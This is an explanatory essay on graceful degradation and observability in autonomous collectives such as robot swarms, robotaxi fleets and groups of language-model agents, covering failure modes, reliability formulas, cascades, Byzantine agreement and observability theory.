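# Graceful degradation and observability in autonomous collectives

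## What the two principles mean

An autonomous collective is a group of robots or software agents that work on tasks together without step-by-step human direction. Two principles from older branches of engineering are relevant to building one. Graceful degradation means that the group's performance declines gradually and predictably as members or resources fail, rather than collapsing suddenly. Observability means that operators can work out the state of the whole group from the information it produces.

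Winfield, Harper and Nembrini, in *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, describe a laboratory robot swarm with no chain of command. Its job is to find an object and surround it, as a future swarm might surround a chemical spill. Each robot broadcasts its own identity and those of its neighbours over short-range radio. When it loses contact with another robot, it checks how many of its remaining neighbours are still in contact with it, and if the number is too low it turns round, which keeps the group together. A robot that senses the object follows a stricter rule and turns back whenever it loses any contact. The resulting difference in motion draws the swarm towards the object.

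A robotaxi fleet is a looser collective. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, had more than 2,500 vehicles at the start of 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Each car drives itself, and human "fleet response" staff answer the queries it sends in particular situations.

Groups of language-model agents, which are text-generating AI models with access to tools, often have a hierarchy. The agent that splits up a task and hands out the pieces is called the orchestrator. In a refund example from *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a planner agent divides the customer's request, a policy agent checks whether the customer is eligible, a tool agent calls the payment system and a verifier agent confirms the result.

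A member is any robot, car or agent in these groups. A leader is a member that assigns work to others or steers them, whether or not the designers appointed it.

### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, terms that people otherwise tend to use interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. In the refund group, a change to the format of the policy agent's output is a fault. The resulting output, which lacks the refund's reason code, is an error. The policy agent fails when it delivers that output, and its failure then acts as an external fault on the tool agent,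 whose request the payment system rejects. A cascade is a chain like this, in which each failure overloads or misleads other members and makes them fail. Many errors never cause a failure, because spare capacity absorbs them or because nothing uses the wrong value.

Members can fail in several ways, and the differences matter. In a complete failure, the member stops working altogether. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes cars that ran out of charge while idling in holiday gridlock and then blocked traffic for hours.

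In a partial failure the member keeps acting and influencing others but does part of its job wrongly. The standard case is a swarm robot whose motors have died while its radio still works. (Avižienis and colleagues apply the same term to a whole system that has dropped to a subset of its services. Winfield and colleagues apply it to one robot, which is the more useful sense for a collective.)

In a Byzantine failure, a member may behave arbitrarily, including by sending different false reports to different members. The name comes from a puzzle in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). A commander orders one lieutenant to attack and another to retreat. When they compare orders, the lieutenant told to attack hears from his colleague that the commander said "retreat". He cannot tell whether the commander is a traitor or the colleague is lying, because he would hear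 the same messages either way. A malfunctioning component that sends out conflicting values can cause the same problem without malice. Engineers had generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one faulty processor, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport) showed that a processor sending conflicting values can defeat any traditional three-processor algorithm.

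Common-cause failure is the failure of several members from one shared cause, such as the software they all run. Unlike the other terms, it concerns why members fail rather than how they behave. One evening in spring 2026, more than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped in Wuhan, some of them in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Police attributed the stoppage to a "system malfunction" and did not elaborate, so the shared cause is a preliminary finding, though so many unrelated breakdowns in one evening seem unlikely.

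Winfield and colleagues argue that a swarm has no common-mode failure point because it has no hierarchy. That seems right for broken parts but wrong for a defect in the program that every robot runs (they discuss design errors under a separate heading). Avižienis and colleagues distinguish the two cases more carefully. Identical copies protect against hardware faults, on the assumption that hardware fails independently. The copies need separate designs to protect against a design fault that recurs whenever the same conditions arise. A swarm of ten identical robots therefore has ten chances to survive a dead motor, but closer to one chance to survive a bug they all share.

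### Two degradation curves

A degradation curve plots a group's output against the number of members that have failed. For a group of ten members that each handle ten jobs an hour, the curve starts at 100 jobs an hour with no failures.

Suppose first that nobody takes over a lost member's work. Output drops to 90 after one failure, 80 after two, and so on until it reaches zero.

Now suppose the survivors divide the lost work among themselves, and each can manage up to 15 jobs an hour. Three failures leave seven members with a little over 14 jobs each, and output is still 100, so the curve is flat up to this point. The fourth failure leaves six members with almost 17 jobs each. If members crash when overloaded, the next crash leaves even more work for the other five, and output falls to zero, possibly within minutes.

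Computer servers do behave this way, and the collapse is hard to reverse. According to Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of its book on running large services, a service that was healthy at 10,000 requests a second and began crashing at 11,000 will almost certainly keep crashing if the load drops to 9,000. This is because most of its servers are down or restarting, and each one that comes back is immediately hit with the full load. If only a tenth of them are healthy, operators have to cut the load to about 1,000 before the service recovers.

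The remedy is to refuse work that the group cannot do. Six members at their limit of 15 would deliver 90 jobs, five would deliver 75 and four would deliver 60, which is better than the staircase at every point. Google's engineers call this load shedding and use "graceful degradation" for a further step, in which the system does less work on each request. Google Cloud's *Design for graceful degradation* gives the example of Google Search. Under heavy load, Search favours results from higher-ranked pages, which makes the results somewhat less accurate, and it recomputes them once the load eases. For a collective, both methods count as graceful degradation if the loss is gradual and operators know its size in advance.

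That last condition matters as much as the slope. The slope shows how much the group loses with each lost member, but an operator can plan around that loss only if it is known beforehand. A group that always loses 20 jobs per failure may be safer to depend on than one that loses nothing until some unknown point. Google's chapter works through the arithmetic for a service with a peak load of 19,000 requests a second, whose clusters (groups of servers) each break at 5,000. Four clusters can carry the peak, so six allow for the loss of two. This calculation is useful only if somebody has measured the 5,000 limit.

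Measuring how a system degrades means pushing it until it fails. Google's search engineers load their clusters beyond rated capacity for this reason, according to Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*. Fault injection is the wider practice of deliberately causing failures to see how the system responds. It also tests the fallback code, which is often the least reliable code in the system because it almost never runs. Google advises regularly running a small subset of servers near overload to exercise the degraded mode.

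The goal is what Avižienis and colleagues call a fail-controlled system, one that fails only in the ways someone has listed in its specification, and only to an acceptable extent.

### Listing the ways to fail

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, is the usual procedure. A failure mode is one specific way a member or the whole group can fail. The analyst lists every failure mode of a member and everything the whole group is supposed to do, then works out how each failure would affect each group task. The result shows which failures deserve the most effort. Winfield and colleagues did this for their swarm, which surrounds an object, with six failure modes and five group behaviours: staying together, maintaining the radio network, moving to the object, avoiding obstacles and surrounding the object.

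| What fails in one robot | Effect on the swarm |
|---|---|
| Motors | The robot anchors the swarm, which hinders three of the five behaviours |
| Radio | The robot gets lost; minor effect on all five |
| Avoidance sensors | Collisions, when avoiding obstacles or surrounding the object |
| Object sensor | None |
| Control system | Anchoring in three behaviours, a lost robot in the other two |
| Everything at once | None, beyond the loss of the robot |

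A robot that fails completely does the swarm the least harm, because it drops out of the radio network and the others steer round it like any other obstacle. If its motors fail but its radio still works, the others still count it as a neighbour, so the rule that holds the swarm together anchors them to a robot that cannot move. Of the 30 combinations, 6 caused anchoring, 9 had minor effects and 15 had none. Winfield and colleagues suggest having robots identify a partly failed neighbour and cut it off from the group, much as an immune system would.

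FMEA results do not transfer well between settings, because a breakdown that is harmless in an open arena, where other robots have room to pass, is not harmless in a San Francisco traffic jam. The swarm analysis was also qualitative, considered faults in one or a few robots, and assumed that a robot's subsystems fail independently. More fundamentally, the table includes only the failures somebody thought of. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations that they have no script for as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond. Anticipating failures is harder in swarms, because their strengths come from self-organisation, which engineers have rarely used. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) found that researchers had given little thought to assessing swarm safety systematically,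 and proposed ten questions for engineers to answer before deployment.

### Two senses of observability

For failures that nobody listed, operators depend on what they can see, and "observability" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse.

State observability comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines. The online notes *Observability* trace it to Rudolf Kálmán in 1960. A system is observable if one can compute its full internal state from its measured outputs. A robot that reports only its position, once a second, may still have an observable speed, because one can calculate speed from successive positions. A mathematical test determines whether a system is observable or not, but it requires equations for how the system changes over time. Engineers have such equations for robots but mostly lack them for language-model agents.

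Operational observability is the degree to which operators can explain what a running system is doing from the records it emits, including when they face a problem they did not foresee. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, the project behind a widely used standard for such records, defines recording as sufficient when developers can investigate a new problem without adding more, which is a demanding test.

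These records are called telemetry, and they come as metrics, logs and traces. Wang and colleagues' account of the refund task shows how they differ. A log is a series of timestamped messages. At 10:21:03.112, the planner agent logs that it has split the request into a policy check, a payment call and a verification. At 10:21:03.458, the policy agent logs that the customer is eligible, and 3 milliseconds later a warning says that its output lacks the expected fields. At 10:21:03.782, the tool agent logs an error because the payment system has rejected the request for lacking a reason code.

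A span records one step, including its start, its end and what happened. A trace links the spans of a single task as it passes from member to member, here from the policy agent to the tool agent to the verifier. All the log lines carry the same identifier, so an operator can match them to the trace. A metric is a number aggregated over time, such as the share of refunds rejected in the past hour. The metric would show that refunds had started to fail. An operator who read only the tool agent's log would probably blame the tool agent. With the trace, the operator can follow the missing code back to the policy agent a third of a second earlier. Failure attribution means identifying which member caused a failure of the whole, and at which step.

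Traces built for ordinary software can miss what goes wrong in groups of agents. Wang and colleagues describe an expense-claims agent that classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and pays for it. Every step in the trace completes successfully, so an automatic check for failed steps finds nothing. They conclude that agent traces must record the content of each input and output as well as the fact that a step took place.

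### Why each principle needs the other

The ten members who share out lost work complete 100 jobs an hour whether none or three of them have failed. An operator who sees only the output cannot tell whether the group has its full reserve or is one failure away from collapse. So the better a group absorbs failures, the more it needs to report them. Avižienis and colleagues call this kind of compensation "masking" and warn that it can conceal a progressive and eventually fatal loss of redundancy. Practical designs therefore combine it with error detection. Google's advice to raise an alert when too many servers enter a degraded mode has the same purpose.

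Records do little good if the group has no safe reduced mode to enter. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, Cyprus Mail reported, but the requests arrived in a spike, the answers came late, and cars stood at intersections with their hazard lights on. The staff were receiving the requests, but the cars stood still while they waited, which is not a safe reduced mode at a junction.

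Wang and colleagues give rough figures for this. They built 32 small tasks, ran each three times and planted a fault in 72 of the 96 runs. They recorded every run in full. When nobody acted on the records, 25 per cent of runs passed, the same share that had no planted fault. With repair after a run ended, the final result was right in 99 per cent of cases, but only 50 per cent were free of unsafe steps, because some actions, such as changing the wrong customer's order, have permanent effects. Interrupting the agent as soon as a monitor detected an anomaly raised the safe share to 87.5 per cent. The monitor caught all 72 faults with no false alarms, but some harmful actions finished before the next checkpoint. That detection rate is a lot to expect outside a benchmark whose designers planted the faults themselves.

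Coverage is the share of members, messages and shared resources that telemetry records. Full coverage of a large group takes a lot of resources, but recording only a few leaders can miss the source of a failure. Recording an orchestrator is useful because its plan shapes everything that follows, and a mistake in the plan can spoil a task before any other agent has acted. In the refund example, however, the planner's log shows a good plan, and the trouble starts with the policy agent. The swarm is a harder case because it has no appointed leader, and the robot with the dead motors ends up steering the whole group. An operator could identify that robot as the one to watch only with some information about all the others.

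## How reliability models describe the loss of members

Reliability engineers often start from the number of working members that a group needs. They call a group of n members that needs at least k of them a k-out-of-n system. If each member works with probability p, and members fail independently of one another, the probability R that the group works is

R = Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n,

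where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members from n. Each term is the probability that exactly i members are working.

In a group of ten members that each work with probability 0.9, all ten work with probability 0.35, exactly nine with probability 0.39 and exactly eight with probability 0.19. The group therefore works with probability 0.93 if it needs eight members and 0.74 if it needs nine. A group that needs nine would reach 0.93 only if each member failed less than half as often.

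A designer therefore needs a good estimate of k, which is hard to get for a swarm. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, thought it "by no means clear" how to determine k. Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, later found a value by experiment for ten small robots that travel together towards an infrared beacon. None of the robots can sense the beacon's direction. Robots with a clear view of the beacon keep slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow do, and this difference moves the swarm forward. The effect needs at least five robots, so k is 5.

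The robots' mean time before failure, eight hours, comes from another team's two-year record of 13 robots. With this value, the swarm's reliability starts to fall quickly after about 100 minutes. After five and a half hours, when each robot has a 50% chance of having failed, the formula gives a swarm reliability of 0.62.

### When one bad member can stop the rest

A robot whose motors have failed but whose radio still works stays in the group and holds the others back. The formula ignores this because it treats every failed member as gone. Suppose, as an extreme case, that any one partial failure stops the whole group, and that each member has a 2 per cent chance of failing in this way. The group then survives only if no member does. The probability of that is 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82, for ten members and 0.13 for a hundred, so in this case adding members makes the group less reliable.

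Winfield and Nembrini put both effects into one formula, R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ, where N is the number of robots, p₁ is the chance that only a robot's motors fail, and p₆ is the chance that the robot fails completely. The first term is the probability that no robot becomes an anchor, and the second subtracts the probability that every robot has failed completely. In their example, p₆ is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.001. Reliability rises from 0.899 with one robot to 0.996 with three, then falls as more are added, reaching 0.905 with a hundred. The best size is between three and four robots, even though complete failures are a hundred times as common as motor-only failures.

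They attach "a clear health warning" to this result. The formula overestimates reliability under complete failures, since it counts the swarm as working when only one robot is left, and underestimates it under partial failures, since a real swarm can sometimes pull itself free of a stuck robot.

Bjerknes and Winfield modelled how a swarm pulls free of a stuck robot. A swarm's diameter grows with the square root of N, the number of robots, and they found that this swarm's speed is inversely proportional to the square root of N. The time it needs to leave a stuck robot behind is a distance divided by a speed, so it grows in proportion to N. A larger swarm also has more robots that can fail, so the number of new failures during one escape grows roughly with N squared. The number that the swarm can tolerate grows only with N, so beyond some size more robots fail during an escape than the swarm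 can tolerate.

The two researchers put that size surprisingly low. In trials with ten robots, the swarm took about 88 seconds per member to escape from one stuck robot, and the results suggested that it copes as long as 90 per cent of its robots work. At that rate, a swarm of 40 would need almost an hour to escape. With a mean time before failure of 8 hours, an average of 4.6 more robots would fail in that hour, while the swarm can tolerate only 4 failures, so its reliability is about 0.5. Raising the mean time before failure to 24 hours increases the largest swarm with a reliability of 0.9 from 20 robots to 70. These results extrapolate from ten robots, as the researchers acknowledge, and the 90 per cent figure in particular may not hold for larger swarms.

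The model applies to "team work", where the result depends on members interacting. In parallel work, any member could finish the job alone, and extra members only speed it up. A robotaxi fleet mostly does parallel work, so a stuck car does not stop the others unless it blocks their road.

### Failures with a shared cause

Every calculation so far multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if members fail independently. The benefit of a majority vote, for example, depends heavily on this assumption. Three voters answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time, almost three quarters less often than a single voter.

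Now suppose that 30 per cent of each voter's errors come from a cause that affects all three at once. This shared cause makes all three wrong in 3 per cent of cases. In the other 97 per cent, each voter errs independently about 7.2 per cent of the time, which produces a wrong majority in another 1.4 per cent of all cases. In total, the majority is wrong in 4.4 per cent of cases.

Adding voters barely reduces the error rate when the voters share a cause of error. Five independent voters would cut the rate to 0.9 per cent, but five voters with the shared cause are still wrong 3.3 per cent of the time, and no number of them can get below 3 per cent. Beyond a few voters, the only useful step is to make the members less alike.

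Zhou, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2007) make the same point about data storage in *Graceful Degradation Via Versions*. They conclude that adding copies to tolerate large shared failures, such as a bad batch of disks or a power cut, costs too much.

For simplicity, the arithmetic assumes that a shared cause affects every voter or none, though a real one may affect only some. It also assumes that wrong voters agree with each other, as they must on a yes-or-no question. On an open question, voters who err independently will often give different wrong answers and fail to form a majority, so shared errors matter even more. The 30 per cent is only an illustration, and the real share for a group of language-model agents has to be measured.

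### Load and cascades

In a group that shares its work, the load determines k. Ten servers that each run at 80 per cent of capacity carry eight servers' worth of work. If two fail, the other eight run at 100 per cent. If three fail, the remaining seven would have to run at 114 per cent, and they begin to crash unless they reject some of the work. The group is therefore an 8-out-of-10 system, and its reliability is the 0.93 worked out above if each server works with probability 0.9. At 50 per cent load, the same ten servers would be a 5-out-of-10 system with a reliability above 0.999. A rise in load can therefore remove most of a group's safety margin even when no server has failed.

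Failures are also not independent when members share a load, because a server that takes over a failed server's work becomes more likely to fail itself. Reliability engineers describe this with load-sharing models, in which each failure raises the failure probability of the remaining members, as when a four-engined aircraft flies on three engines. Winfield and Nembrini doubt that such models suit their swarm, since a failed robot does not give the others more to do, but they think the models may suit robots that sort or carry objects.

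The ten servers spread lost work evenly, but work in a network follows particular routes, so a lost member's load lands on particular neighbours. *Cascade-based attacks on complex networks* (Motter and Lai, 2002) gives a simple model of this. Every pair of nodes exchanges one unit of traffic along the shortest path between them. A node's load is the number of these paths that run through it, and its capacity is (1 + α) times its initial load, where α is the spare margin. The simulation removes one node and recalculates the paths. Any node whose load now exceeds its capacity fails, and the simulation recalculates the paths again until no node is overloaded.

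A small invented example shows how the margin can be in the wrong place. Two teams of ten agents communicate through two relays. Of the 100 pairs that span the teams, 90 have their shortest path through relay A and 10 through relay B. With α at 0.5, A can carry 135 paths and B can carry 15. A can therefore carry all 100 paths if B fails, but if A fails, the 100 paths overload B, which also fails, and the teams lose contact. To back up A, B would need room for 100 paths, ten times its usual load, which an engineer would not guess from B's ordinary traffic.

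Motter and Lai found the same asymmetry in large networks. They simulated networks of about 5,000 nodes in which a few nodes have very many links. When a random node failed, the network stayed almost whole on average. When they removed one of the most heavily loaded nodes from a network with a margin of 20 per cent, more than 3,000 others failed or lost their connection. With a margin of 100 per cent, the network still lost more than a fifth of its nodes. A comparison network in which every node had exactly three links had no cascades, even with a margin of 5 per cent.

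They also ran the model on a map of the western United States power grid. Removing one heavily loaded node cut the largest connected part to less than half its size, even with a 100 per cent margin. Removing the nodes with the most links did not set off a large cascade. The dangerous member in that network was the one carrying the most traffic, which a count of links would not have identified.

*Nonlocal effects and counter measures in cascading failures* (2015) applies the model to links instead of nodes and describes a case in which a broken link overloads others far away from it. An operator who monitored only the area around the broken link would have missed the overloads.

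The review *Critical phenomena in complex networks* (2007) calls the model "very simple though representative", which seems fair if its percentages aren't read as forecasts. The model gives every pair of nodes the same traffic, sends that traffic along the shortest path even when it is congested, and removes overloaded nodes permanently. Real operators reroute and refuse traffic, and restart crashed nodes. The model therefore describes cascades in which operators don't intervene or can't intervene fast enough.

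Motter and Lai describe their networks as "robust-yet-fragile", citing earlier work on the removal of several nodes. Around 2000, the physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle gave a more general argument for this property, which they called "highly optimized tolerance". In their standard example, a forester wants as much timber as possible from land where lightning strikes some areas more than others. The best plan is to plant densely and put most of the firebreaks where lightning is common. Fires there stay small and the yield is high. If the lightning moves to an area with few firebreaks, most of the forest can burn. On this view, the fragility comes from the optimisation, because protecting against expected failures uses resources that would otherwise protect against unexpected ones.

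The argument explains relay B well, since a capacity of 15 is the efficient choice for its ordinary traffic. It is less useful for design because it does not identify which unexpected failure to prepare for. Designers can still get general protection by accepting some waste, such as relays of equal capacity or firebreaks in quiet areas.

### How much service remains

A group that degrades gracefully has many states between working and failed, which a k-out-of-n model does not represent. John Meyer, a computer engineer at the University of Michigan, introduced the idea of performability in 1980 to deal with these states. In the abstract of his paper, reproduced in ResiliNetsWiki's *Performability*, Meyer starts from the point that engineers must treat performance and reliability together when a system's performance can degrade. Meyer's *Closed-Form Solutions of Performability* describes the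 method, in which the engineer chooses a performance variable Y, such as jobs per hour, and works out the probability of each value it can take.

The three designs behind the earlier degradation curves serve as an example. In the first, the survivors do not take on lost work. In the second, they share it until they crash. In the third, they share it but refuse the excess. Each of the ten members works with probability 0.9 and can handle at most 15 jobs an hour, and 100 jobs arrive every hour.

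| Members working | Probability | Jobs an hour, no sharing | Sharing, crash on overload | Sharing, refuse excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.349 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.387 | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 0.194 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 7 | 0.057 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.011 | 60 | 0 | 90 |
| 5 or fewer | 0.002 | 50 or less | 0 | 75 or less |
| **Average output** | | **90** | **98.7** | **99.8** |

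On average output the second design easily beats the first. It also delivers nothing at all 1.3 per cent of the time, which the first design practically never does. A hospital might prefer the first and a parcel depot the second, and a single reliability figure would hide the choice from both. (The third design beats them both, but someone has to build and test the refusal.)

The table describes the group at one moment. To cover a whole shift or mission, engineers assign an output rate to each state, model how the group moves between states as members fail and return, and add up the output. *Performability Analysis Using Semi-Markov Reward Processes* (Ciardo, Marie and colleagues, 1990) extended an earlier method of this kind to a broader class of models.

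Performability is only as accurate as the probabilities used to calculate it and the choice of Y. The probabilities in the table come from the independence formula, and a bug shared by the members would shift much of the probability to the bottom row. If Y counts completed jobs, a partly failed member that completes them wrongly appears to be working normally.

### Agreeing in advance on weaker guarantees

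A group that loses members may do less work or do it less correctly. *Specifying graceful degradation* (Herlihy and Wing, 1991) addresses the second possibility. The designer lists the constraints that a program's correct behaviour depends on. While all of them hold, the program must meet its preferred specification. Each weaker set of constraints has a looser specification, which permits extra behaviour that is "undesired but tolerated". Herlihy and Wing call this arrangement a relaxation lattice because the specifications form a branching order from strictest to loosest.

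Suppose that delivery robots work from a shared job list. The designer relies on every robot being notified immediately when a job is added or when another robot takes one.

| What still holds | What the group guarantees |
|---|---|
| Both | Robots do each job once, in order of arrival |
| Only news of jobs taken | Robots do each job once, perhaps out of order |
| Only news of new jobs | Robots keep to the order, but two may do the same job |
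| Neither | Jobs may be out of order and repeated, but robots never invent one |

A designer might set tighter guarantees, such as letting a job move ahead of the one directly before it but no further. What is tolerable depends on the work. A repeated delivery run wastes an hour, but a repeated refund pays the customer twice, so the designer of a refund group might choose to have the group stop rather than risk a repeat.

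Herlihy and Wing apply the method to crashes and broken network links, to reads that come too soon after a write, to conflicts over shared items, and to security breaches in which a program gains powers it should not have. The last is unusual, since most reliability models leave out misuse. The method covers only the assumptions that somebody wrote down. The operator also needs telemetry to know which row of the table currently applies.

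Zhou and colleagues turned the idea into three levels for stored data, each with a number. Their system keeps old versions of everything. When the latest data is unavailable, it responds from an earlier state and counts the commands missing from that state.

A library of source code with two packages illustrates three levels of guarantee that a system can give when it loses data. Programmers update Perl in January, Python in February, Perl in March and Python in April, and the system then loses the March version of Perl. At the strictest level, it returns the library as it stood in February, which leaves out two updates. At the next level, it may combine January's Perl with April's Python. This leaves out only one update, but the two versions never existed together, and April's Python may need a feature from March's Perl. The loosest level also lets the system undo a command that links the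 two packages, such as a count of all the code at the end of March. In general, a stronger guarantee means older data, and the user can pick the weakest guarantee that is still safe for the purpose. The three levels cover only reading. If users also make changes during the outage, conflicting versions can appear, and someone has to merge them afterwards.

*Benign Failure Models for Shared Memory* counts a construction as gracefully degrading if, when too many of its components fail, the whole fails only in the ways that the components do. A team whose agents can only crash should at worst crash as a team. This matters when the team is itself a member of a larger group, whose designers would have prepared for it to crash but not to send wrong answers.

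### Members that send false reports

A group needs more spare members to tolerate false reports than to tolerate crashes. To reach agreement when up to f members may be Byzantine, it needs at least 3f + 1 members. A group of four can tolerate one Byzantine member, a group of seven can tolerate two, and a group of ten can tolerate three.

Counting replies shows why. A member cannot wait for all n replies, because f faulty members may never answer, so it has to act on n − f of them. Two honest members may act on different sets of replies, but the sets share at least n − 2f senders. If all the shared senders were liars, they could send the two members conflicting replies and lead them to different decisions. To guarantee that at least one shared sender is honest, n − 2f must be greater than f, so n must be at least 3f + 1. With three members and one liar, each honest member acts on two replies,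 and the only shared sender may be the liar.

The bound depends on how members communicate. If messages arrive within a known time and carry signatures that nobody can forge, loyal members can agree despite any number of traitors, as Lamport and colleagues showed in their original paper. If messages can take arbitrarily long, no fixed procedure can guarantee agreement even when the only possible failure is one member silently stopping, because the others cannot tell a dead member from a slow one. The classical bounds also assume that only members fail, not the links between them. *Tight Bounds on Channel Reliability via Generalized Quorum Systems* (Naser-Pastoriza, Chockler and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact conditions for agreement when both can fail.

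A more practical worry for language-model agents is the value of f. Ten agents can outvote three liars, but if all ten run on the same model, a message that deceives one may well deceive the rest.

The bound also gives no guarantee once four of ten members are faulty. *Degradable Byzantine Agreement* (Vaidya and Pradhan, 1993) describes a scheme that weakens the guarantee in stages instead. It gives full agreement with up to m faults. With more than m but no more than u faults, the honest receivers may split into two groups, one holding a default value, such as "stay where you are", and the other sharing a single value. This requires more than 2m + u members. Ten members can therefore have full agreement up to three faults and no guarantee beyond that, full agreement up to two and the weaker kind up to five, or full agreement up to one and the weaker kind up to seven. A group whose default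 action is safe could reasonably choose the last option. Zhou and colleagues cite a storage system that makes a similar trade-off, with 3f + 1 servers keeping a weaker form of consistency when between f and 2f of them are Byzantine.

Robots often need to agree on a number, such as a heading or a temperature, and it can be enough for their values to move closer together over several rounds. In ordinary consensus, each member repeatedly replaces its value with an average of its own and its neighbours' values. A single member that keeps sending the same false number can pull the whole group to that number. In 2013, Heath LeBlanc and colleagues analysed a remedy in which each member sorts the values it receives, discards up to F of those above its own value and up to F of those below, and averages the rest. F is the number of neighbours expected to send false values.

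Suppose that a robot measures 20 degrees and its neighbours report 19, 21, 22 and 95. The plain average is 35.4. With F set to 1, the robot drops 95 and 19 and averages 20, 21 and 22, which gives 21. If the liar reports 21.5 instead of 95, the robot drops 22 and 19 and keeps the lie, which does little harm because it lies between honest values. The same holds for any false value that survives the cut. If it is above the robot's own value, the robot has discarded F others at least as high, and at least one of them is honest because there are only F liars in total.

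The method guarantees that honest members reach a common value within the range of their starting values, though it may not be the true average. This guarantee requires a well-connected network. If the members of two clusters hear mostly from their own cluster, each cluster can discard the other's reports as extreme, and the two never converge. LeBlanc and colleagues therefore require that, for any two separate subsets of members, at least one contains a member with enough neighbours outside its own subset. If each member may have up to F lying neighbours, 2F + 1 outside neighbours are enough.

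Discarding extreme values does harm when those values are correct. In a swarm searching for a chemical spill, the first robot to reach the spill reports a reading far higher than any other robot's, and its neighbours discard that reading.

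## What observability theory says about which members to measure

When robots agree on a heading by averaging with their neighbours, each robot's heading depends on the headings around it. Measuring one robot's heading over time therefore gives some information about the others. Control theorists have an exact test for whether that information is enough to work out every robot's heading.

### Kálmán's rank condition

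Let x be the list of all n members' values, called the state. In a linear system the state changes according to x′ = Ax, where x′ is the rate of change and A is a fixed matrix of numbers for how strongly each member's value affects every other. The measurements are y = Cx, where C picks out the measured members. Stacking C, CA, CA² and so on gives the observability matrix:

O = [C; CA; CA²; …; CAⁿ⁻¹]

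Kálmán's condition is that the system is observable exactly when the rank of O is n.

A sensor's reading gives one equation about the unknown state. The reading's rate of change gives a second, the change in that rate gives a third, and so on. The rank is the number of these equations that are independent, and finding n unknowns requires n independent equations. Equations beyond the last row of O add no new information. If the rank is below n, some different states produce identical readings forever, so no further measurement or computation can distinguish them.

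In *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs*, Parlangeli and Notarstefano (2011) apply the condition to members that average their values. Each member's value changes at a rate equal to the sum of the differences between its neighbours' values and its own, or x′ = −Lx in matrix form. The graph Laplacian L has each member's number of neighbours on its diagonal, −1 for each linked pair and 0 elsewhere.

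### A line of three, and a hub with ten workers

Take three members in a line, with the middle one linked to both ends. The table gives the rows of O for two positions of a single sensor. (It uses L instead of −L, which changes some signs but not the rank.)

| | Sensor on the middle member | Sensor on an end member |
|---|---|---|
| C | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| CL | (−1, 2, −1) | (1, −1, 0) |
| CL² | (−3, 6, −3) | (2, −3, 1) |
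| Rank | 2 | 3 |

With the sensor in the middle, the third row is three times the second, so it adds no information. The operator learns the middle value and the sum of the two end values, but not their difference. If the middle member is at 20, the readings are the same whether the ends are at 10 and 30 or both at 20.

Measuring the end member is enough to work out the values of all three. If the values are 10, 20 and 60, the sensor reads 10 and its reading rises at 10 a second. That rate equals the gap between the end member and its only neighbour, so the middle member is at 20. The rate is also growing by 20 every second, which is possible only if the member at the far end is at 60.

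In a network of one hub and ten workers, each linked only to the hub, the hub's value changes at a rate equal to the workers' total minus ten times its own value. The workers' total changes at the opposite rate. Both rates depend only on these two quantities, so measuring the hub over time reveals only its own value and the workers' total, which are two of the system's eleven dimensions. The hub behaves the same whether two workers are at 10 and 30 or both at 20. Measuring a single worker instead reveals three dimensions: that worker's value, the hub's value and the total of the other nine.

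Full observability needs sensors on at least nine of the ten workers. If two workers have no sensor, one's value can be higher and the other's lower by the same amount without affecting the rest of the group. Nine sensors are enough because any measured worker's rate of change gives the hub's value, the hub's rate of change gives the workers' total, and subtracting the nine measured values gives the tenth.

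### Members that look alike

The middle of the line and the hub both fail because the members around them are interchangeable. In *Controllability of Multi-Agent Systems from a Graph-Theoretic Perspective*, Rahmani, Ji and colleagues (2009) worked out the general rule for steering a group through one leader whose value an operator sets. If swapping some of the followers would leave every link unchanged, including the links to the leader, the leader cannot bring the group to every state. Interchangeable followers receive the same push, so the leader cannot drive their values apart.

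The rule carries over to measurement because L is symmetric. Parlangeli and Notarstefano note that an operator can fully steer such a group from a given set of members exactly when measuring those members makes the group fully observable. In a group of ten where everyone is linked to everyone, the members are interchangeable, so the operator needs nine sensors. Rahmani and colleagues point out that a leader with many links should bring the group to agreement faster, but that the links also make symmetry more likely. A member chosen as leader for speed may therefore be a poor choice for measurement.

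They also give a counterexample showing that a lack of symmetry does not guarantee control. In it, a leader is linked to every member of a network with no symmetry, yet still cannot fully steer the group. The reason lies in how the other members, the workers, affect this leader, or hub. When two workers average with each other, one gains what the other loses, so their total does not change. Measuring the hub therefore reveals only its own value and the workers' total, however the workers are linked among themselves.

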